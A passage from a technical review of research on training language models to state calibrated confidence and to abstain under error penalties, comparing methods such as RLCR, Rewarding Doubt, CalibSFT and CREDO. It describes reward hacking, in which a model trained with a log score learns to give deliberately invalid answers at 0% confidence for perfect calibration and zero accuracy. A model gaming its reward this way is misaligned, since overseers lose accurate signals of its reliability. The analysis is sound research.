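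Suppose a model is 98% sure that the Yankees lead among teams and 70% sure that the user is asking about teams. Its confidence that it has told the user what they wanted to know is then 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69%. If it states 98%, a grader who accepts either reading will find it well calibrated, but one who knows what each user meant will find it overconfident by 29 points. The instructions would be at fault, because they should have asked separately how likely the answer is to be correct under the model's reading and how likely it is to be what the user wanted to know.

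*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts published methods for measuring uncertainty by what researchers check them against. Of 159 papers, 146 check against correctness, 11 against support from the supplied text, six against faithfulness and only three against a defect in the question, such as ambiguity. So there is little evidence on whether a model's confidence reflects uncertainty about the question. More than half of the 146 report only how well the scores rank answers, not whether answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time.

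ProbabilityBench avoids such confusion by instructing the model to give the probability that the paper is accepted, even if rejection is more likely, and not its confidence in whichever outcome it would choose. Without that instruction, a model that assigns rejection an 80% probability could reasonably report either 20% or 80%.

### Missing reports and wrong grades

An examiner can check calibration only on the questions a model answers, so abstentions can hide poor calibration. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 54 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the examiner then makes it answer the other 40, and it states 50% confidence each time but gets only ten right, its ECE over all 100 is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points. Abstaining may well have been the right choice, but the model's ECE on the first 60 isn't comparable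 with that of a model that answered everything.

Counting each abstention as a wrong answer stated at 0% makes the problem worse, because each one earns a perfect Brier score and a model could get a perfect total by never answering. Reporting coverage next to the calibration figures is better. An examiner can also ask for a best guess and a confidence in a separate session to see what the model would have done. P(IK) also avoids the problem because it gives a probability for every question, whether or not the model answers.

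Gaps can also come from outside the model. In ProbabilityBench's world about leaked secrets, a content filter blocked 16 replies from Gemini 3.8 Flash. These were less than 2% of the model's replies in that world, but Dai and colleagues left it out of that comparison because it had too many unusable replies under the rule they had set.

Grading errors distort the calibration check even when no reply is missing. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. When a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence, the grader will mark 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of its answers as right, so the model will appear overconfident. When the model states 10% confidence, the grader will mark 14% as right, so the model will appear underconfident.

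Grading errors can reduce measured discrimination even more, especially when a model makes few mistakes. If a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and its confidence scores separate them perfectly, its AUROC is 1. If the grader rejects 5% of the right answers at random, it counts 45 of them as wrong along with the 100 real errors, and the AUROC drops to about 0.84. Grading errors can also make a model look better. If a grader tends to accept replies that sound confident, high confidence and good grades will go together whether or not the answers are right.

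Amit and colleagues designed SALT to remove such errors, but its exact marking can count correct work as wrong. One task is to copy out a DNA sequence with each letter replaced by its partner, and the program compares the two sequences position by position. If the model skips one letter, everything after it shifts by one place, and later letters count as right only by coincidence. The model may have been justifiably sure of each replacement and wrong only about the position. When Amit and colleagues lined the sequences up before comparing them, the results changed on some tasks. They kept the strict comparison because they consider it more realistic. That choice is reasonable for a user who needs the whole sequence, but the strict comparison is too harsh a measure of whether the model knew how to replace each letter.

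## Can training make stated confidence match correctness?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, at least on questions like the ones it trained on. On unfamiliar tasks the improvement is smaller, and much of it comes from the model stating lower confidence on all questions.

In 2022, before today's reasoning models, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers. They trained it to match its measured accuracy, so if GPT-3 solved 60% of a certain kind of sum, it learned to state about 60% confidence after each one. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) points out that confidence trained this way can't be more accurate than the estimates the model learns to copy.

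Most recent work uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually give a reply 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A given answer then earns the same score whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence, so this training doesn't favor one confidence level over another.

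### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the squared error of the stated confidence to the usual reward. Their method, RLCR, pays

R = z − (q − z)²,

where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99 points, while a wrong one stated at 90% loses 0.81 and a wrong one stated at 10% loses only 0.01.

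Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The correctness point is then worth p on average, and the average squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as with any Brier score. Subtracting one from the other gives

average reward = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected score by reporting q = p, which gives an expected score of p². Since p² grows with p, the model should also give the answer it thinks most likely. If it is 60% sure of Yogi Berra and 20% sure of Joe DiMaggio, answering "Berra" with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while answering "DiMaggio" with 20% confidence scores 0.04.

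The point for a correct answer is essential. Without it, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. The model can then get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed the point and kept training a model that had already learned to answer well, its accuracy fell to zero.

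### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't combine with a correctness point in the same way. An honest report then earns, on average,

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
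| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under the log score, with one point for a right answer, a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence scores better on average than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward to 3 points lowers that threshold to about 13%, but Damani and colleagues prove that no finite reward removes the incentive, because the log penalty has no upper limit. RLCR uses squared error, which can't exceed 1, so one point is enough.

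They also built a task to expose the problem, in which a model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. Trained with the squared error, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and was well calibrated. Trained with the log score, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

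The log-score model didn't collapse on ordinary questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The instructions may matter too, because the model was told in the prediction task that it could give the invalid answer, whereas on HotpotQA it would have had to discover this by chance.

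Rewarding Doubt uses the log score but prevents the model from exploiting it by giving wrong answers with very low confidence. The model writes its answer first, and the training software treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence that follows. The model gains nothing by changing its answers, and its accuracy hardly changed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also clip the stated confidence slightly short of 0% and 100% to avoid infinite penalties. Clipping alone wouldn't have prevented the exploit, since a wrong answer at the lowest permitted confidence would still earn the top reward.

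ConfTuner, which Yibo Li and colleagues published in 2025, applies the Brier score to the confidence tokens themselves. For each answer it adds up the squared errors of all the values that the model could state, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

loss = Σ P(q) × (q − z)².

The loss is lowest on average when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest to p. Rewarding Doubt and RLCR score only the value the model writes.

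### Results before and after training

In RLCR's main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had only one and a third had neither, so the model could hardly answer many of them. The table shows results for HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present, and averages over six question sets not used in training.

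| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When training rewarded only correctness, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. It also outperformed a second full-sized model used only to judge the answers, and its lead was larger on unfamiliar datasets.

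RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of what might be wrong before it states its confidence. The analysis helped, but RLCR's reward mattered more. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model rewarded only for correctness wrote the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The stated confidences could also contradict one another. If only one answer can be right, 80% confidence in Berra in one session and 70% in DiMaggio in another add up to an impossible 150%. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals across different answers clustered around 100%, but on other datasets they were often well above that.

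Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model output a confidence score as a whole number from 0 to 10. In the table, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and MedQA (medical exams) are multiple-choice sets that the model didn't train on.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
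| CommonsenseQA | 68.6% → 71.6% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| MedQA | 50.7% → 51.6% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |

On trivia, a single confidence report from the trained model separated right from wrong answers better than agreement among repeated answers, which requires several replies and reached an AUROC of 0.82. On the unfamiliar sets, the gain in discrimination was between a third and three fifths as large.

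A TriviaQA answer counted as right if its words overlapped enough with an accepted answer, so "Lawrence Peter Berra" would be marked wrong if the key listed only "Yogi Berra". A model trained on these grades learns to predict what the grader will accept, which is usually but not always what is true.

Two other teams have since tried versions of the same idea and got quite different results. Damani and colleagues trained only the analysis and the confidence, using the squared error, and got an AUROC of just 0.53 on HotpotQA. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs in mathematics of 0.81 for Rewarding Doubt and 0.82 for RLCR. So it isn't clear that training the answer and the report together is better than training the report afterwards.

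### Correctness or the model's own spread as the target

Some methods train a model to match its stated confidence to how consistent its answers are, rather than to whether they are correct. Eikema and colleagues, for example, add hedges such as "possibly" to a model's own answers according to how often it repeats them, then fine-tune the model on the hedged answers. The training questions therefore don't need verified answers.

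Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened. It answers "1912" seven times and "1932" three times, and the correct year is 1932. Training could target very different levels of confidence for these answers.

| Target | For "1912" | For "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer | 0% | 100% |
| Model's success rate on the question | 30% | 30% |
| Average of the two | 15% | 65% |
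| Agreement with its other answers | 70% | 30% |

A model that learned the agreement target perfectly would be faithful, but it would be more confident in the wrong date. The target could not correct a mistake that the model repeats every time.

Correctness is a noisy target because each answer is either right or wrong. The success rate is steadier, but it is the same for "1912" and "1932". Several of the newest methods therefore use a mixture of the two. In the example, the mixed target averages 30% over the ten answers (0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 65%), so it doesn't make the model overconfident or underconfident overall.

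Correctness is the better target for stated confidence when there is an answer key. When there isn't one, agreement is a reasonable substitute, provided the user knows what the number means.

### Habitual confidence values

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence levels that the model states, and before this training models state very few different levels. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

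The prior slows learning because the push towards any value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Under a squared-error reward,

push towards q = P(q) × (average reward for q − average reward overall).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model states 90% confidence in 99 replies out of 100 and 30% in the other one. The average penalty is 0.57 for stating 90% and 0.21 for stating 30%, so the model would score much better by switching to 30%. But the gradient towards 30% is only 0.01 × 0.356, or about 0.004, because the model so rarely states it. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.09, about 25 times stronger. In practice, a group of eight replies has a 92% chance of containing no 30% report, which leaves training with no such report to reinforce.

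The habit was still visible after RLCR training. Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not rise during this training. This seems inconsistent with their final tests, in which AUROC on mathematics was 0.82 for the RLCR model and 0.72 for the untrained model. The habit therefore evidently limits the improvement from RLCR but does not prevent it.

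Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answered each training question 50 times, and the confidence target for each answer was the average of its correctness (0 or 1) and the model's success rate on that question. Because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that more of the training covered intermediate values. The model learned confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it wouldn't imitate its own mistakes.

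Adding this step improved all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With RLCR, it reduced calibration error in mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight sets of other questions, calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, while AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. It also helped when the model could state its confidence only as "low", "medium" or "high".

### Learning to answer and learning to report

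RLCR sometimes makes a model less accurate than training on correctness alone, although in theory it never rewards a model more for giving a worse answer. Damani and colleagues found that plain RLCR lost under 1 percentage point of accuracy on the kinds of question used in training and up to 1.6 points on other tasks. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports losses of 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and more than 7 for a Llama model (from 59.5% to 52.1%). Wang and colleagues, however, found a gain of about 1 point.

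The formula suggests one possible reason for the losses. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², so the difference between them is

1 − (1 − q)² + q² = 2q.

With a correctness reward alone, a correct answer always earns 1 point more than a wrong one. Under RLCR, a model that honestly states 10% confidence on a hard problem earns only 0.2 points more for solving it than for failing. Honestly stating low confidence therefore weakens the incentive to learn from the problems the model finds hard. Some training software rescales the rewards within each group of replies, which partly cancels this effect.

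RL-ARC asks the model to state its confidence c in its answer and its confidence r in the reasoning behind it. It subtracts from the RLCR reward a multiple of (c − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. This is meant to allow high confidence in an answer only when the reasoning also seems sound. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost (56.9% with correctness alone, 54.8% with RLCR, 56.5% with RL-ARC) and reduced calibration error from 0.22 to 0.18.

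The additional deductions come at a price that Lee and Lee don't discuss, which is that honesty is no longer the best policy. If both multiples are 1 and the model knows only that its answer has probability p of being right, the reward is highest when it states

c = p / (1 + p(1 − p)).

For p = 50%, that is 40%. The reward favours understatement, which improves calibration whenever a model is still overconfident, even if the model has learned nothing about its own reliability. This fits their own comparison, in which the deduction for wrong answers alone gave the lowest calibration error of all the versions on unfamiliar tasks, 0.15, but also the lowest AUROC, 0.53.

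Another way to reduce the conflict is to score the two parts of a reply separately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DCPO, which rewards the answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for closeness to a mixed target. But DCPO measures closeness by the absolute difference, which encourages a model to exaggerate its confidence or its doubt. In the bridge example, the mixed targets are 15% for seven answers and 65% for three. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right should state 30%, but the average absolute difference is smallest when it states 15%.

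### Reading the confidence without sampling it

When a model writes its confidence as text, the software picks the number at random, using the probabilities the model gives to several candidates. Suppose the model gives "95%" a probability of 0.7 and "85%" a probability of 0.3 after one answer, and the reverse after another. The written number will often be the same for both answers. The weighted averages, 92% and 88%, would show that the model is more confident in the first.

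Fan and colleagues call their alternative CREDO. They set aside two tokens that have no other use, one standing for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and a short analysis, the software looks up the probabilities of the two tokens and computes

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

The software never samples the confidence c, so c can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly instead of relying on sampling to produce a useful value. CREDO also gives more weight in training to surprising outcomes, such as a wrong answer with a high c.

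The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics. The last column counts the different cut-offs at which an operator could tell the model to abstain, and it covers three runs for every method. In the other columns, the figures for CREDO come from a single training run and the rest are averages of three.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, as written | AUROC, averaged over possible digits | Usable cut-offs |
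|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 21 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 15 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 22 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.09 | 0.93 | – | 372 |

The finer scale is useful for selecting answers. Among the half of the mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's. CREDO also transferred fairly well. After training only on programming problems, its calibration error on mathematics was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for RLCR.

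CREDO barely adjusts a poorly calibrated initial c when it is close to 0 or 1, because the adjustment is proportional to c(1 − c). It also requires the model's token probabilities, but a company that runs its own model could compute c and show it next to the reply.

### Knowledge of one's own reliability, or only lower confidence?

An overconfident model can improve its calibration by lowering every stated confidence by the same amount. This works without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and it leaves AUROC unchanged. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning came close to doing this on unfamiliar questions, where calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.25 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

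The Brier score can separate the two effects. If a model states its average accuracy, a, as its confidence after every answer, its Brier score is a(1 − a), even though its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, so stating that confidence every time would score 0.235. The correctness-only model scored 0.37 and RLCR scored 0.21. A model could therefore achieve about five sixths of the improvement by learning only its average accuracy.

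The same calculation gives rather discouraging results for tasks outside the training data. The AUROC column compares the model before and after this training.

| Study, model and method | Brier score after training | Brier score of a constant report | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
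| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, CalibSFT and RLCR | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.71 |

In two of the six cases, the trained model did worse than it would have by stating the same confidence after every answer. For Qwen2.5-7B with RL-ARC, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.16, but AUROC rose by only 0.01, so the model barely improved at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The best results, from Damani and colleagues, show a real but limited ability to do this on unfamiliar test sets. The studies used different training data and test sets, so the table isn't a ranking of methods.

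Even a higher AUROC doesn't prove that a model has learned more about itself. It may only have learned to report its confidence in finer steps, since much of the information it reports was already in the model before that training. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, averaging over the possible digits raised the correctness-only model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 without any confidence training, so it ranked its answers as well as RLCR did. A probe of the untrained Llama model's internal state reached 0.82 on TriviaQA, not far below the 0.86 that Rewarding Doubt achieved.

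Some evidence suggests that the training also teaches something more general. On medical and everyday questions, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.55, while Rewarding Doubt's was 0.64 to 0.66. RLCR also beat its separate classifier on unfamiliar datasets. Training seems mainly to teach a model to reflect existing signs of doubt in its stated confidence, and a modest part of this skill seems to carry over to new subjects.

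A convincing test would use a subject absent from training and compare the model's stated confidence after training with both a constant confidence level and the best confidence score extractable from the same model without confidence training. Beating the constant requires some information about which answers are wrong, while beating the extracted score requires information that training added. It would also be worth testing larger models, since none in these studies has more than about nine billion parameters.

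### Ambiguous and out-of-scope requests

None of the five studies tests whether a model's stated confidence, after training, responds properly to ambiguity or to requests outside an assigned task. They do cover questions outside a model's knowledge, since SimpleQA and TriviaQA include many facts that a small model never learned.

The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs come closest to requests outside a supplied document. But the reward still compares the answer with the original key, so a model that remembers the answer earns full marks even if no paragraph contains it. The training therefore teaches the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be true, rather than to report whether the documents support it.

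Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested questions with several right answers, asking the model for its confidence in each answer. Training on ordinary trivia reduced the calibration error on these questions from 0.53 to 0.18, and training on multi-answer questions brought it to about 0.1. The questions were clear, though, so this test does not cover questions with several meanings.

Some of the questions in these studies are probably ambiguous but not marked as such. Wang and colleagues and Lee and Lee both test on NQ-Open, the collection of search queries from which AmbigQA took its questions, and more than half of AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous. A model trained with an answer key that contains only one reading of each question would learn to state the probability that it has guessed both the reading and the answer. For the World Series question, that might be 69%, and the figure wouldn't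 show that nearly all the doubt is about what the user meant. One could check by adding "I mean a player" and asking again, since confidence in "Yogi Berra" should jump only if the doubt was about the reading.

RLCR also gives a model no reason to ask what the user meant. A clarifying question counts as a wrong answer, so it earns at most 0 points, and only if the model states 0% confidence. A guess with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence accurately, which is above zero whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore answer every question with accurate confidence and leave others to decide whether to use the answer.

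## Do models decline when they are likely to be wrong, and can they be trained to?

A model can state accurate confidence and still answer every question. If it replies "The bridge opened in 1912 (20% confident)", the 20% may be accurate, but under most penalties for errors the model should have abstained.

A model's internal confidence seems to affect whether it abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, as it chose between answering and abstaining. They measured how its internal activity differed when it was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and used that difference to push the model towards higher or lower confidence. It abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest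 towards high confidence. The measured difference already includes the model's inclination to abstain, so some of the effect may not depend on any estimate of being right.

Even if confidence drives the decision, the model may be using a cut-off of its own instead of the one in its instructions.

### What following a threshold implies

Suppose a model is 95% sure that the Yankees lead among teams, 80% sure that the answer to another question is Yogi Berra, and 60% sure of a bridge's opening date. If it answers only when its confidence exceeds the correctness threshold t, it answers all three questions at t = 0.5, the first two at t = 0.75, and only the first at t = 0.9.

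As long as the stated threshold t doesn't change the model's estimates, the model can't decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one, so coverage can't rise as t rises. For example, if the model declines to give the bridge date at t = 0.5, its estimate is at most 50%, but giving the date at t = 0.9 would require an estimate above 90%.

A model that always abstains or always answers passes both checks, so an examiner also has to test whether the model's decisions change with t and whether its answers are right often enough to be worth giving.

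### Models told about a penalty

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told models the points for right and wrong answers to four-option questions and asked them to score as high as possible. The points for right and wrong answers were +1 and −8, +1 and −4, +4 and −1, or +8 and −1. If declining scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 89%, 80%, 20% or 11%, respectively. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model should never decline under the last two settings.

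According to a summary in Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, frontier models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers grew, but less often than the scoring warranted. They made better choices about whether to answer when they were given the decision without the question, or when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps.

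In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on three question sets, but the models' abstention rates stayed nearly flat. Adding an instruction to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. A model that always abstained would score 0. The last column shows the result of applying the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence afterwards.

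| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-Next fail for different reasons. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only at 91% confidence or higher. GPT-5-nano usually answered even though its stated confidence was about half that. Qwen3-Next's main problem was its confidence estimates, which were so high that, had they been accurate, answering would often have been the right choice and otherwise only a small mistake. Discarding answers afterwards if their stated confidence was below the threshold raised all ten models' scores, but none rose above 0, so declining every question would still have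 been better.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also tested telling models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. Moon reports that the large models in that study abstained more as the threshold rose but often did not follow it accurately. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should have declined only when it considered its answer almost certainly wrong.

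In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model how answers would be scored, asked for its confidence and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 70%. After each abstention, they made the model guess anyway, which showed how many right answers it had withheld. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects.

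| Method | Coverage | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told it may say "I don't know" | 29% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM instructions | 56% | 64% | 81% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence, same coverage | 56% | 66% | 82% |

When allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini lost more than half of its right answers, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Models declined far more selectively with the I-CALM instructions, which also outperformed the cut-off on average across three models, though not for GPT-5 mini.

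But 35.5% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave under I-CALM were wrong. At the announced payoffs, it earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining most strongly influenced the models' decisions. Moon interprets their results to mean that whether abstaining earns anything matters much more than how much it earns.

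### Two words that matter more than the threshold

Moon, an independent researcher, tested this more directly on small open models. He used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The instructions used the version of Kalai and colleagues' open rubric that gives t points for abstaining. In half of the runs, Moon added a line instructing the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

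The table shows the percentage of the same 500 factual questions on which each model abstained. The last two models are among eight others that Moon tested for comparison.

| Model | t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With "I abstain", t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
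| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, average abstention was 0.8 percentage points lower at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5. Without the line, it was 5.5 points lower, so the models answered more when errors were penalized more heavily.

Moon also tested four models that abstained between 38% and 66% of the time with the line. Raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points, even though abstention had more room to rise than it did from 93%.

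In the question-by-question check without the line, no fixed estimate could explain the decisions on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the checkpoint, with OLMo 3 the worst. With the line, that share was 8% or less. The nearly constant abstention could therefore mean that the models followed the rule but rated almost every answer below 50%. Those estimates would have been badly wrong, since a better estimate drawn from the same models could pick out 46% of the questions, and 71% of the answers to those were right.

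Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, abstention rates were 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of the rule. The rate was 9% with a request to keep the reply to a few words, and 55% with permission to say "I don't know" and no threshold. Similarly, in Kim and Jung's removed-option test, telling models to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty.

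The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly abstained more as t rose. But when Moon gave his four final checkpoints 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, none abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75. On the penalty scale, OLMo 3 scored −0.36 at t = 0.75, almost the same as GPT-5's −0.31 on the original SimpleQA. Yet OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of the questions and got all 24 of its answers wrong, while GPT-5 can answer about half of SimpleQA correctly, a difference that neither the score nor the abstention rate alone would show.

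Moon fixed his main hypotheses before grading, but the evidence for this is mostly his own records. His results may not hold for larger models. For instance, OLMo 2 32B scored well above zero at t = 0.75 without the extra line, although it didn't abstain more often as the threshold rose either.

### When the model doesn't have to estimate

A model might ignore a threshold because it has no good estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. To test this, Moon showed each model a question with one of the model's own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The model should give the answer when the stated probability is above the threshold t, so at 80% it should answer if t = 0.5 and abstain if t = 0.9.

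He measured how much the chance of answering fell between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 in cases where the rule reverses the decision, and subtracted the fall in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores t scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold also scores below 1, but these models' cut-offs were also in the wrong places.

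The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice abstractly, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51. The model's own answer evidently interferes with its choice. Some checkpoints' own assessments of the answer affected their choices about as much as the stated probability did, so for them a low score doesn't prove that they can't apply a threshold.

Models that did well on this test didn't always do well on real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, but the extra line barely changed how often they abstained, as the earlier table shows.

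### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can also let the model answer everything and have a separate program decide which answers to show. Moon used P(True), the model's rating of whether its own answer is true. Raw P(True) was too high, so he used graded examples to correct it. If answers with a P(True) of about 0.95 are right 70% of the time, the program treats 0.95 as 70%. It shows an answer only if the corrected figure is above t.

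Coverage can't rise with t under this method, because the program compares a fixed number with the threshold. The next table compares the method with the "I abstain" line, using averages over the 12 checkpoints. Scores are in points per question above the score for always abstaining, and the last column is for a program that has perfect information about which answers are right.

| t | Coverage: "I abstain" line | Coverage: external threshold | Score: "I abstain" line | Score: external threshold | Score: perfect selection |
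|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better only at t = 0.5. Most of that advantage probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear difference in how well the two methods chose which questions to answer when both answered the same number.

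The conversion in this table also used graded answers to the test questions. When Moon converted P(True) using TriviaQA questions and applied the result to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had always abstained. With the datasets swapped, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5. Both errors probably occurred because the same P(True) corresponds to a lower chance of being right on PopQA, which has more obscure subjects.

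### Training a model to say "I don't know"

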